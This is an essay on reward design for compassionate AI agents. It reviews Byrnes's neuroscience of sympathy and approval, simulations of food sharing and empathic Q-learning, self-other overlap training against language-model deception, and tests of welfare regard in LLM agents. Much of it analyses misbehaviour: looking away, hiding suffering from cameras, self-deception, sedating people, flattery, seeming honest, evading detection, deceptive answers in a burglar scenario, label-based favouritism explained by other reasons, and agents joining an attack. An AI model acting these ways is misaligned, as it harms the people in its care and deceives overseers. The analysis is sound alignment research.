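Byrnes also uses the circuit to explain why people want others to like them. Eye contact triggers it strongly, and people who make eye contact with someone are usually thinking about that person. Someone whose circuit fires mostly at such moments will learn to want people to be pleased with *her*, not just to be pleased. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes therefore divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, two of which concern friends. People get Sympathy Reward when their friends are happy rather than suffering, and Approval Reward when their friends think well of them. He adds that Sympathy Reward can also motivate people to ignore suffering.

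### What would confirm or refute the circuit

Byrnes is most confident about the division of the brain, the innate detectors and the predictors. He feels fairly good about the withdrawal of attention and the reading of other people's feelings. He describes the compassion/spite circuit itself as much more speculative and "oversimplified at best." The title of the 2026 preprint version still calls the whole proposal a sketch.

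Nobody knows where the person signal would be. Byrnes's best guess is one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic area, the region at the center of the parental circuit in mice. He suggests looking for it by first locating an innate detector, such as the one for faces, then tracing the cells it connects to and studying them one by one. The face detector is probably in or near the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that processes visual information. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would speed up the search, and he thinks one is possible within years.

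Researchers would need to find the cells and also test whether they work as proposed. If they do, silencing them should stop an animal from reacting to what others feel but leave its reactions to its own pain normal. However, rodents may not be a good test. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed trapped rats only if they were friendly toward them. He admits that a simpler mechanism could explain such results. Rats might find another rat's happy squeak directly rewarding, without simulating its feelings.

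The withdrawal of attention is easier to test in people. The cortex produces a small electrical response to each heartbeat. If Byrnes is right, that response should weaken for a fraction of a second when a person sees a face, and weaken more than when they see an equally striking object. If it stayed the same or grew stronger, that would be strong evidence against the central step of his theory. Ordinary brain scans are too slow to show so brief a change, and asking people wouldn't settle the question because, according to Byrnes, they rarely notice such short lapses of attention.

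Patients with brain damage could provide another test. Byrnes guesses that the amygdala predicts one's own stress around Zoe, and that the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex predicts Zoe's stress. If so, damage to those cortical areas should leave an employee nervous around Zoe but less responsive to how Zoe feels.

Existing brain scans are consistent with Byrnes's theory but don't favor it over the many explanations researchers already had. The anterior midcingulate cortex responds both to one's own pain and to other people's, as would be expected of a predictor trained on one's own pain and then applied to others'. The striatum is active both in compassion and in enjoyment of someone's misfortune, which would make sense if one circuit produced both by changing a sign.

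### Agents that share food

Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man asked what an agent's reward must contain before it will help another agent at all. They reported their first simulations in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and extended them in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). The idea came from capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh with a monkey that has none.

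In the simplest simulation, one agent, the Possessor, has food and the other, the Partner, does not. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low, and it then stays low until the agent eats. The Possessor can either eat, which makes its own energy high, or pass food to the Partner, which makes the Partner's energy high. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

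Yoshida and Man gave each agent a drive, *D*, which measures how far its body is from the state it should be in. Here the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. The reward is proportional to the fall in drive from one step to the next:

*r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *β*(*D*<sub>*t*</sub> − *D*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)

where *β* is a positive constant. In some conditions, the Partner's drive also counted toward the Possessor's:

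*D* = *D*<sub>self</sub> + *w* · *D*<sub>partner</sub>, with *w* = 0.5

Separately, they varied whether the Possessor could observe the Partner's energy.

| Could the Possessor see the Partner's need? | Did the need enter its own drive? | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the Partner was hungry |
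| Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, when the Partner was hungry |

The formulas explain the pattern. Suppose the Possessor has high energy, the Partner is hungry, and *β* is 1. If the Possessor passes its food, it takes a 10% chance of going hungry, an average loss of 0.1 × 2.94 ≈ 0.29. Without the coupling, it gains nothing from passing, so it should always eat. With the coupling, feeding the Partner lowers the Possessor's own drive by 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47, for an expected net gain of about 1.18. If both are hungry, eating is worth 2.94 and passing only 1.47, so the Possessor should feed itself first. It also can't gain by letting the Partner go hungry and then feeding it, because its drive would first rise by as much as it later fell.

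Yoshida and Man show from the rules alone that a Possessor with no coupling never benefits from passing food, so it is no surprise that seeing the need was not enough. In the simulation, agents learned to share by trial and error once the coupling was in place, and information about the Partner's need made their help better targeted. The simulation can't show that animals or people need such a coupling, since they may have other reasons to share, such as expecting a favor in return.

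In a later simulation, two agents moved around a field collecting food, and an accident occasionally left one of them unable to move until the other fed it. The agents had a selfish reason to help, because a partner they kept alive could later rescue them. Even so, agents without the coupling did not learn to help, while coupled agents fetched food for a stranded partner. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the agents discounted future rewards by 1% per step. A rescue 500 steps away therefore counted for less than 1% of its full value, so this was not a strong test of whether self-interest could produce helping.

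### Reading a partner's expression

In those simulations, the program gave the Possessor the Partner's exact energy or drive, information that no real animal or robot could count on having. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an outward "expression," a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same rule to the Partner's expression. This resembles Byrnes's idea of a predictor that learns from one's own feelings and then responds to someone else's.

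They tested this in a corridor with food at one end and a trapped Partner at the other. Each agent used 0.003 units of energy per step and died when its energy reached −1, so a Partner that started at 0 and never ate would last about 333 steps.

| Did the Partner's estimated need enter the Possessor's drive? | Average survival, in steps |
|---|---|
| No, the Possessor only saw the expression | 356 |
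| Yes, but the Possessor did not otherwise see it | 2,147 |
| Yes, and the Possessor also saw the expression | 2,625 |

Possessors that only saw the expression apparently let the Partner starve. In the coupled conditions, the Partner survived for a long time, but how long varied widely between runs. Surprisingly, coupled Possessors that read expressions with a random rule instead of a learned one also kept the Partner alive for well over 1,000 steps on average. Even a random rule produces a number that changes with the Partner's energy, which may be enough to make feeding the Partner worthwhile some of the time.

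The method depends on both agents expressing hunger in exactly the same way. That may be a reasonable simplification for two monkeys, but an artificial agent that learned only from its own low battery could not use this method to read a human face.

### No way to stop being affected

None of these agents could escape the Partner's need. In the first simulation the Possessor could only eat or pass food, and in the corridor it could also move left or right and pick up food. Walking away did not help, because the program added the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own at any distance. The Possessor also could not look away or change *w*.

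These simulations therefore correspond to the difficult-escape condition in Batson's experiments, where people help whether they feel distress or compassion. Yoshida and Man begin their paper with the "personal distress" that people feel at others' suffering, and their reward fits that description well. The Possessor gets its reward when the total drive falls, whether the fall is caused by the Partner's recovery or by anything else.

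An easy escape could be added by giving the Possessor a third action, closing a door, which would remove the Partner's drive from the total. When the Partner was hungry, closing the door would lower the Possessor's drive by 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.50, slightly more than the 1.47 from feeding the Partner. The Possessor would also need to close the door only once, instead of feeding the Partner whenever its energy ran low. An agent that maximized this reward would learn to close the door, and the Partner would starve.

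### Swapping places with a cat

Another approach changes how an agent values situations instead of what it feels. Many agents learn a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward they can expect after taking it. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates these values. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, added a second network that also takes another agent's situation into account. The program constructs an imaginary scene in which the two agents have swapped places, and the first network estimates how good that scene would be for the learner. The second network then learns a weighted average:

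value = *s* × own value + (1 − *s*) × value after swapping places

where *s* is the agent's selfishness. At *s* = 1 it is an ordinary, self-centered learner.

In one test, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that moved at random, and either could injure the other in a collision. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived for less time, partly because injuring the cat removed the only danger to the robot. In the other test, a robot and a human collected batteries, and each extra battery was worth less than the one before. They divided the batteries most equally when the robot gave itself and the human equal weight.

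Bussmann and colleagues had to write the place-swapping step by hand. It worked even when the cat was out of the robot's sight, so this robot, too, could not avoid the other's situation by looking away. The method also assumes that others want what the agent wants. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may benefit from being plugged into a wall socket, but a cat would not. The procedure is like telling people to imagine themselves in the victim's place rather than to imagine how the victim feels.

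### Making a language model represent others like itself

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained language models to process statements about another person more like statements about themselves. They did not change rewards or values. They hoped the training would make the models less deceptive, and based the idea partly on studies in which unusually altruistic people showed more overlap between their brain responses to their own pain and to other people's.

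The training used pairs of prompts that differed only in who was involved. In one, the model has the goal of stealing an object and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, a man called Bob has that goal and the model must suggest a room to Bob. The researchers recorded the activations, the numbers that a chosen layer of the network produces, for both prompts. They then adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference between the two sets:

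loss = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*<sub>self,*i*</sub> − *a*<sub>other,*i*</sub>)²

In the test scenario, the model's goal was to steal an expensive object, and a burglar called Bob asked which room the object was in. The three models sent Bob to the wrong room in 73.6%, 100% and 100% of cases before training, and in 17.3%, 9.4% and 2.7% after it. Simply asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. After training, they could still work out where Bob believed an object was with at least 95% accuracy, so they could still distinguish between Bob and themselves.

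The results did not always carry over to new situations. In a story about a treasure hunt, the two larger models completely stopped deceiving Bob, but the smallest still deceived him 99.7% of the time. The training prompts were also very similar to the main test. A model that has to suggest a room to itself should name the one with the object it wants, so it may simply have learned to give the same answer when the prompt mentions Bob.

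Byrnes had already criticized Marc Carauleanu's earlier arguments for relying on overlap. If a model later earned rewards for deceiving people, further training could teach it to treat "Bob" and "you" differently again. Carauleanu and colleagues found some evidence against this in a simple game, where a small agent became less deceptive even though the game still rewarded deception. But they kept training the agent for overlap the whole time, so the result doesn't show whether the effect would last after that training stopped.

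The experiments also measured deception, not helping. In the main test, a model answers honestly by telling Bob, a burglar, where to find something valuable, which it can do without any concern for him or the owner of the house.

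## Which response an artificial agent should be rewarded for

Yoshida and Man's simulated agents could not get away from a partner's need, so they never had to choose between helping and escaping. A real machine could usually escape. A robot on a burn ward, for example, could turn its camera to the wall, mute its microphone or roll out of the room. Whether it helps instead depends on what it is rewarded for.

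### The price of looking away

Suppose the robot finds the burned boy in pain. His suffering is 10, and each point of it lowers the robot's reward by 0.5. Helping ends the suffering but takes time and energy, which lowers the reward by 3. Looking away lowers it by 1.

| What the robot does | Reward if perceived suffering counts | Reward if believed suffering counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stays and does nothing | −5 | −5 |
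| Helps | −3 | −3 |
| Looks away | −1 | −1 − 5 = −6 |

If the reward counts suffering only when the robot perceives it, the robot looks away, because that scores −1, the highest score available. If the penalty for looking away is 4 instead of 1, the robot helps, because helping scores −3 and looking away scores −4. Batson's distressed participants behaved similarly, helping mainly when escape was difficult. A designer who tested the robot only with the larger penalty would think it was reliably helpful.

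If the reward depends on what the robot believes about the boy, looking away no longer raises it. With its camera to the wall, the robot still believes he is in pain, so helping is the best option. This reward is as unpleasant as the other and contains no warmth, yet the robot helps even when it could easily leave, which is the behavior Batson used to identify compassion.

A reward based on belief can also make it worthwhile to find out who needs help. Suppose the robot is outside a closed door and thinks there is an even chance that the boy behind it is suffering at 10 or not at all. If it leaves the door closed, it loses 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If it opens the door, it has to help half the time and loses 1.5 on average, so it should open it. A robot that responds only to perceived suffering loses nothing while the door stays closed, so it should never open it.

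Byrnes thinks human reward depends on belief. In *Social drives 1*, he points out that someone who sees a large spider doesn't feel better after closing her eyes. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he imagines being offered a bubble tea for his spouse if he destroys a planet of peaceful aliens, too far away for anyone ever to find out. He would refuse because the thought of their suffering would immediately be unpleasant. He had previously explained such cases partly by pauses in learning when the other person is absent, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he corrects this and says that what matters is rewarding the right thing, in this case the belief that the aliens are happy.

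Most artificial reward functions depend only on visible behavior and the state of the world. Byrnes argues that an agent trained this way can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught. Likewise, an agent penalized when cameras record suffering can avoid the penalty either by preventing the suffering or by keeping it off camera.

To reward beliefs, engineers would have to read them out of the agent's network. Byrnes suggests letting the agent watch many videos of people, then finding and labeling the concepts it has formed for people's emotions. But he warns that if the engineers keep training the agent on new labels, it will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the engineers intended. If they stop, its concepts will change as it learns, and the old labels will lose their meaning. He leans toward continuing to train on new labels but has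 no real solution.

### How self-deception reopens the exit

A robot that loses reward for believing the boy is in pain can gain by believing he is fine. Suppose that misleading itself reduces its reward by 1, the same as looking away did. Its reward is then −1 − 0.5*b*, where *b* is the suffering it still believes in. This is more than it would get for helping whenever *b* is below 4, so the robot can gain by badly underestimating the boy's pain, even if it doesn't deny it entirely.

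A robot with accurate beliefs can't do this just by choosing what to look at. Behind the closed door, its average estimate is 5 whether it looks or not. Designers could therefore train the part of the agent that forms beliefs on predictive accuracy rather than reward. That would help, but in Byrnes's account people feel this kind of reward only while they are thinking about the other person. A robot built the same way could know that the boy is in pain and think about its cleaning schedule instead.

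*Social drives 1* lists five ways in which people fail to feel for someone who suffers. They may not think about him, or may notice him without seeing him as a person, for instance by concentrating on his deformities rather than his face. They may see him as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe that he is doing well. Byrnes argues that people have a motive to enter these states, because another's suffering is unpleasant. In the worked example, if the robot can give up 1 unit of reward to see the boy as unimportant, and this cuts the weight of his suffering from 0.5 to 0.1, its total reward is −2, which is again higher than its reward for helping.

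The simplest step designers could take to block some of these routes would be to lock Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting so that the agent treats everyone as a friend. He thinks such an agent could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But his circuit uses what the agent has learned from its own feelings to recognize other people's, so an agent without spite might fail to recognize it in others.

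### Paying for relief

Rewarding a robot for relieving suffering, instead of punishing it when someone suffers, could give it a reason to cause harm. A designer might prefer this approach because a pleasant reward seems closer to compassion. Suppose the robot receives 0.5 for each one-point fall in suffering and no penalty for a rise. Relieving the boy earns it 5, minus 3 for the effort, for a gain of 2. If hurting him takes no effort, the robot could then hurt him and relieve him again, gaining another 2 each time. It would receive nothing for preventing an injury.

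If the robot loses as much reward when suffering rises as it gains when suffering falls, it loses 5 for hurting the boy, gains 5 for relieving him, and still loses 3 for the effort of helping. Each cycle leaves it with a net loss of 3, so it has no reason to start. Yoshida and Man's reward also counts changes in both directions.

But a reward for changes also creates little urgency. While the boy's suffering stays at 10, the robot loses nothing. If rewards count for 1% less with each minute of delay, helping now is worth 2 and helping in an hour is still worth about 1.1. A robot that loses 5 for every minute he suffers has a much stronger reason to hurry. An unpleasant signal can therefore be useful, provided the robot can stop it only by helping.

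### What else Sympathy Reward encourages

Byrnes's Sympathy Reward responds to what people believe about their friends, but it still has side effects. It may lead someone to give a friend what she herself would enjoy, or to relieve one person at another's expense. It may also favor comfort now over health later, which is a serious fault in anyone who changes dressings, because this can hurt the patient now but protects their health later.

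A robot that responds to how the boy seems to feel is also easier to manipulate, because he can summon it by screaming whether or not he is in pain. Byrnes adds that people have an incentive to make themselves really feel whatever gets the response they want.

The most serious problem with Sympathy Reward is that it favors pleasant feelings over what people want. Suppose heavily sedating the boy ends his suffering and leaves the robot with a reward of −2. Since −2 is higher than −3, the robot does better by sedating him than by treating the cause of his pain. If the robot is also rewarded for the boy's pleasure, it gets more reward when he is awake and happy, but more still when a drug keeps him blissful. Byrnes thinks a very powerful AI with only this reward might end up "strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips."

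People feel some of the same pull, but few of them drug their unhappy friends. They also don't always look away from suffering, although that is often the easiest way to feel better. Byrnes considers this the more interesting puzzle and proposes several answers. Anxiety can keep people's attention on a suffering friend even when they would rather think about something else. Love and a general drive to think about other people may keep them involved. They also enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate, because others would admire them for it. These suggestions are plausible, but Byrnes doesn't test them or estimate how much each one contributes.

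### Approval Reward

Approval Reward turns negative when a person's friends, or people they admire, think badly of them. Byrnes holds that just imagining these people's approval produces a little of the reward, and he suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day. He calls the result pride. A nurse alone with the boy at night may stay because she takes pride in being the kind of nurse who would.

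Approval Reward in effect adds a penalty for looking away. Suppose the earlier robot, which responds only to perceived suffering, also loses 2.5 when people disapprove of it. If they are certain to notice, looking away now scores −3.5 and the robot helps. If there is a 10% chance that they will notice, the expected loss from disapproval is 0.25 and the robot looks away. An agent far more capable than the people around it might reduce the chance of being noticed to almost zero.

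Byrnes argues both sides of this problem in an imagined debate. His pessimist thinks people are honest largely because they can picture getting caught, but a superintelligent agent might not be able to. His optimist replies that some people care how they would look to Jesus, or to a cartoon character who can't catch them. Byrnes concludes that pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power but won't do so automatically. Fultz and Batson's experiments give the optimist some support, because they linked compassion to helping even when nobody would know, though the students they tested had grown up among equals who often did find out whether someone had helped.

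Approval also creates dangers. Byrnes expects an agent that wants immediate approval to flatter people, and one that wants their eventual approval to brainwash them. He also thinks an agent will learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people's reactions depend more directly on how it seems. The ward robot might learn to look attentive whenever the boy's parents visit.

How an agent encounters people may affect which motive it develops. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* traces the wish to be liked to moments when others are paying attention, so an AI trained mainly in conversation might learn to want approval more than it wants people to be happy. Byrnes suggests that watching videos of people could produce Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because people on screen never react to the viewer.

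Byrnes wants both rewards in the agent, so that the pride and respect for norms that come from approval restrain the pursuit of pleasant feelings. Sympathy Reward overwhelms everything else if it is too strong and does nothing if too weak, so he infers that some setting in between should work, but he doesn't know what it is. He tentatively prefers an agent that mainly wants to work out what is true and tell people, with social drives secondary. He expects even that plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

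### A separate reward, or a desire that grows from an unpleasant one

Byrnes distinguishes a reward, which is a signal in the brain, from a desire, which is a learned idea that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. If a nurse feels relief whenever her young patient settles down, she may come to want him to be comfortable. But if she feels the same relief whenever she leaves the room, she may come to want to leave.

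The same unpleasant signal could therefore produce both compassion and empathic distress. Batson's ultimate goals are desires in this sense, not reward signals. The nurse's ultimate goal may be the boy's comfort, even if helping him ends an unpleasant signal in her brain.

Byrnes holds that desires last only while they keep predicting reward. A robot that responds to the suffering it perceives can expect relief from either comforting the boy or closing the door, and closing the door is easier. If the robot instead responds to the suffering it believes is happening, closing the door brings no relief, so any desire to close it should fade.

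A learned desire can outlast the conditions that produced it, at least for a time. Agents that plan ahead judge plans by what they have learned to value, before any reward arrives. Byrnes gives the example of people refusing an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, though taking it would be rewarding. A robot that learned to help in a room with no exit might likewise ignore a door that opened later, because leaving would not make the boy comfortable. But if it ever left and found that the unpleasant signal stopped, it would begin to learn to leave. Designers therefore can't assume that an agent trained where escape is impossible will keep helping where escape is easy.

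Human compassion probably involves more than relief from something unpleasant. Compassion training increased positive feelings in Klimecki's first study without reducing negative ones, and mother rats kept fetching pups they could have left alone. Byrnes's circuit allows for this, since it also rewards a friend's pleasure. But he uses Approval Reward to explain why people who relieve someone's suffering end up feeling better than they did before the suffering began. Batson found that compassionate participants also felt better when chance had spared the victim and nobody could give them credit, which doesn't fit well with that explanation.

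### Choosing among the candidates

Besides shared distress and concern for believed welfare, a designer could try to reward something like parental care. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed giving AI a maternal instinct. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the only model we have of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby." In April, TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that he was still repeating and expanding the idea. He wants "AI mothers rather than AI assistants," on the grounds that people can fire an assistant but not their mother.

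Hinton wants a motherly AI to do more than comfort people. According to one of his slides, quoted in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, such an AI would want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential." He also thinks only caring AIs will protect people from rogue ones. An advantage of the comparison to a mother is that a parent doesn't stop caring about a child who is out of sight.

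But a baby has only narrow control over its mother. It can make her get up at night, but it can't decide where the family lives, and a good mother ignores its wishes whenever she thinks they would harm it. Adults would not want an AI to treat them that way. Parents also favor their own children, so designers would have to decide whom the AI regarded as its own. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* objects that the proposal assumes a maternal instinct exists, and notes that Hinton also pointed to the social pressure on mothers. To the extent that this pressure explains their care, his proposal would also need something like Approval Reward, with the same weakness when nobody can hold the AI to account. Byrnes doubts that love needs separate treatment, because he thinks it relies on much the same engineering principles as his two social rewards.

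An agent could also be rewarded for respecting what people say they want. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that people have a drive to fulfill others' preferences, which grows out of constantly simulating one another. On this view, an AI has to simulate people better to follow instructions better, so progress in ability may also bring progress in safety. That is too optimistic, because an agent can also use its knowledge of what people want to exploit them, as a con artist does. It would still need a reward for giving people what they want.

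Such a reward would stop the robot from sedating people who prefer to stay awake. But the burned boy may beg the robot to leave his dressings alone, and an unconscious accident victim can't ask for anything. An agent could also satisfy people's wishes by persuading them to want less.

| What the agent is rewarded for | What it does when looking away is cheap | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Less suffering in view | Looks away | It avoids or hides people who suffer |
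| Better welfare, as far as it can tell | Helps, unless it can fool itself | It makes people comfortable against their will |
| The safety and growth of those in its care | Stays involved | It overrules them and neglects outsiders |
| Fulfilling expressed wishes | Helps those who ask | It misses people who can't ask, or changes what they want |

Concern for believed welfare looks like the best foundation, because it gives the agent a reason to help a stranger who is out of sight and hasn't asked. Expressed wishes should limit how it helps, at least for adults who understand their situation. Shared distress may still be useful as information about who is suffering, but ending it should not be the agent's goal. This judgment rests on arithmetic and analogy, because it couldn't be tested on the simulated agents, which had no exit.

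### Tests with language-model agents

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested how AI agents based on language models respond when another agent seems distressed, in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*. They placed five models in seven work settings, each with a second model that they could help or ignore. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Whether such models feel anything is unresolved, so "distress" here means only what an agent writes.

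In one test, Claude had to choose between continuing its own task and abandoning it to help a peer with a difficult proof. The peer's scripted message expressed one of five levels of distress. Claude continued its own task when the distress was moderate or lower, and nearly always helped when it was high or extreme. In another test, Claude monitored conversations and could step in when one agent was abusing another. It always stepped in when this meant leaving fewer than three other conversations unchecked, and did so less often as that number rose toward 200. This second result covers only the three of six conversations in which the number left unchecked affected whether Claude stepped in.

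Comforting words and practical help often did not go together. Grok almost never comforted another agent, but it was the most willing to give up its own place in a queue for computing time. Claude offered a lot of comfort relative to its practical help, while GPT did the reverse. Responsibility seemed to matter too, since Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted an agent they were managing in 43% of cases but supported a struggling peer in only 14%.

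Labels also affected whom Claude helped. In a resource-sharing task, Claude gave resources to a GPT model labeled as Claude 51% of the time, but to a Claude model labeled as GPT only 15% of the time. It usually explained its choices by citing efficiency or its own task, without mentioning the label. When Claude designed experiments on other models, it voiced more concern for larger ones (a rank correlation of .86). Byrnes lists discounting those who seem unimportant as one way sympathy fails, though Cassel and colleagues think the concern for larger models may be reasonable.

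These results don't show that Claude has compassion in Batson's sense. Claude could easily have ignored the struggling peer, so its help resembles that of compassionate participants when escape is easy. But the test took a single turn, and nothing indicates that reading the message was unpleasant for Claude or that ignoring it would have brought relief. Cassel and colleagues say they measured only apparent regard for another's welfare. An agent might also help because it sees cooperation as useful, or because it avoids anything that resembles harm.

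The test also shows that such agents may be easy to manipulate. The researchers wrote the peer's messages themselves, and a few desperate sentences were enough to take Claude off its task. Helping another agent can be dangerous in other ways. Cassel and colleagues cite an investigation of a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers." It isn't clear that they did so out of concern for the other agents' welfare.

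Lessons from brain-like agents only partly apply to language models. These models first learn to predict text written by people, who often comfort one another, so they can produce kind words without any reward for another's welfare. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that making a reinforcement-learning agent with general intelligence safe is a different and much harder problem than making today's language models safe. But he thinks his warning about rewards for visible behavior would also apply to future language models if they get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning. As training depends more on reward, it matters more whether a model can earn that reward by avoiding signs of suffering instead of relieving it.

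Researchers could test this by giving an agent a mute button. The agent would repeatedly receive messages from a struggling peer and could help, ignore or mute the peer. The researchers would vary the penalty for each option. After a mute, a third agent would mention that the peer was still stuck. An agent that responds only to the distress it observes should mute the peer when the penalty for muting is small, and the later news should change its behavior little. An agent that acts on its beliefs about the peer should help from the start, or at least go back to help when it hears the news.
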